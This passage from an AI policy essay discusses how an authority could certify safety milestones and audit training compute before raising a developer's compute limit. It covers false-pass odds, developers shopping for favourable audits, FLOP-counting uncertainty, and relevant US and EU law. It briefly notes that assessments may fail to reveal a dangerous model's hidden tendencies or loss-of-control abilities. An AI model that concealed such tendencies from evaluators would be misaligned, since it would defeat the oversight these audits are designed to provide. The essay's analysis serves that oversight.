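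The same error can occur without a formal retest. A developer might hire three auditors and submit only the most favourable report, which would put it in the third row of the table. The authority could prevent this by requiring developers to register every audit before it begins and submit every result. Even with the sample milestone's limit of one attempt a year, a false claim would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three years, which is another reason for the certificate to expire after 12 months.

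A second test helps more if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Suppose half of the false passes come from a blind spot that every test shares. After two passes, a claim is then about 76% likely to be true, instead of 90%. Two certifiers that used the same AI agents to read the same transcripts could easily miss the same things, so the second should use different tools and staff.

The reward for passing also affects how reliable a pass is. If a larger compute allowance tempted developers to file weak claims, and only 10% of claims were true, a claim that passed once would have just a 33% chance of being true. A filing fee or a waiting period after a failure would discourage weak claims.

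The 90% and 20% figures are invented, and nobody can currently replace them with reliable ones. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control, or even cyber and biological weapons abilities. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop these methods later with the companies it measures. A writer on Redwood Research's blog argues that neither current tests of ability nor exercises with planted flaws strongly support claims that an assessment would reliably reveal a dangerous model. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it judged that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, and it was only "moderately confident".

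An authority could still begin with methods that outsiders can repeat. But it should estimate the methods' error rates on models with known flaws before it grants any extra compute based on the results, and the first increases should be small.

### Counting compute and judging risk

The AI Futures Project's simplest continuing scheme would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. The scheme avoids estimates of risk, and an auditor can check these shares against records. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but the Project thinks this would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk, because nobody could prove that the judgement was biased.

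One objection is that every check ends in a human judgement. A monitoring system may find that a company's chips did more work than its records show, but a person has to decide whether that is an accounting mistake or a hidden project. Someone under political or commercial pressure can explain away such evidence.

The Project's own scheme requires several such judgements. An auditor would have to confirm that the customers are real, and that an outside firm is not producing training data and sending it back. Safety research is so hard to tell from capability research that the Project would mostly avoid the question by requiring companies to publish the safety work. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay for that research and share the benefits with its rivals. Auditors would still have to decide which details, such as a model's architecture, the company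 could withhold.

Auditors need good access even to count FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. An auditor who knows only these facts has to guess how busy the chips were. At 30% of their maximum, the run used 2.3×10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50% it used 3.9×10²⁶. The difference is 0.22 OOM, which is more than a year's growth at an allowance of 0.2 OOM a year. An auditor with the training logs could narrow this range considerably, and the Project suggests that devices on the data centre's network could check compute use more directly.

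The objection is correct, but compute audits are still less uncertain than safety audits. Two competent auditors with the same logs should reach nearly the same FLOP count, and if they didn't, a third could find the mistake. Two assessors with the same safety case could differ in good faith by a factor of 25, as in the example with three estimates.

A conditional limit needs audits of both compute use and safety milestones, because compute records can show whether a developer stayed within its limit but not whether it has qualified for a higher one. The authority could at least separate the two decisions by having embedded evaluators check the compute logs continuously and a separate panel rule on the few claims that would change the limit. A weak or biased panel could then misjudge a milestone, but it could not also hide a violation of the current limit.

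### What existing law supplies

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. As drafted in 2025, the state's Assembly Bill 1405 would also have AI auditors enrol in a public registry, through which people could report misconduct. Enrolment in such a registry would not show that an auditor could judge whether a milestone had been met.

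Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds a requirement for outside audits. OpenAI's blueprint, which draws on the state laws, would similarly have an independent auditor check every year whether a large developer complies with its safety obligations, including its own framework. Khan points out that such an audit would not test whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without learning whether its models had become easier to understand, so an audit under the Illinois bill could not certify that a milestone had been met.

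Federal law in the United States offers less. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks of using their models internally, according to Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Those reports could start an incident investigation, but the bill has not passed. Under the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI counts its November pilots towards that promise, although the access is narrower than Altman had pledged. The accord is voluntary, and a company that chooses its own evaluators and can end the arrangement would struggle to prove anything to its rivals.

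The European Union comes closest to having a certifier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. The Commission can demand documents, including figures for training compute, and can test models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require access to source code, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. Developers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

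Those powers cover much of the hypothetical procedure, from filing to appeal. But they concern models that developers offer on the EU market, and may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research. The AI Act also doesn't limit compute growth, so the Commission would have no limit to adjust after making a finding. It could establish that a training run had passed a stated number of FLOP, but it would need a new law before it could permit a larger run in return for meeting a safety milestone.
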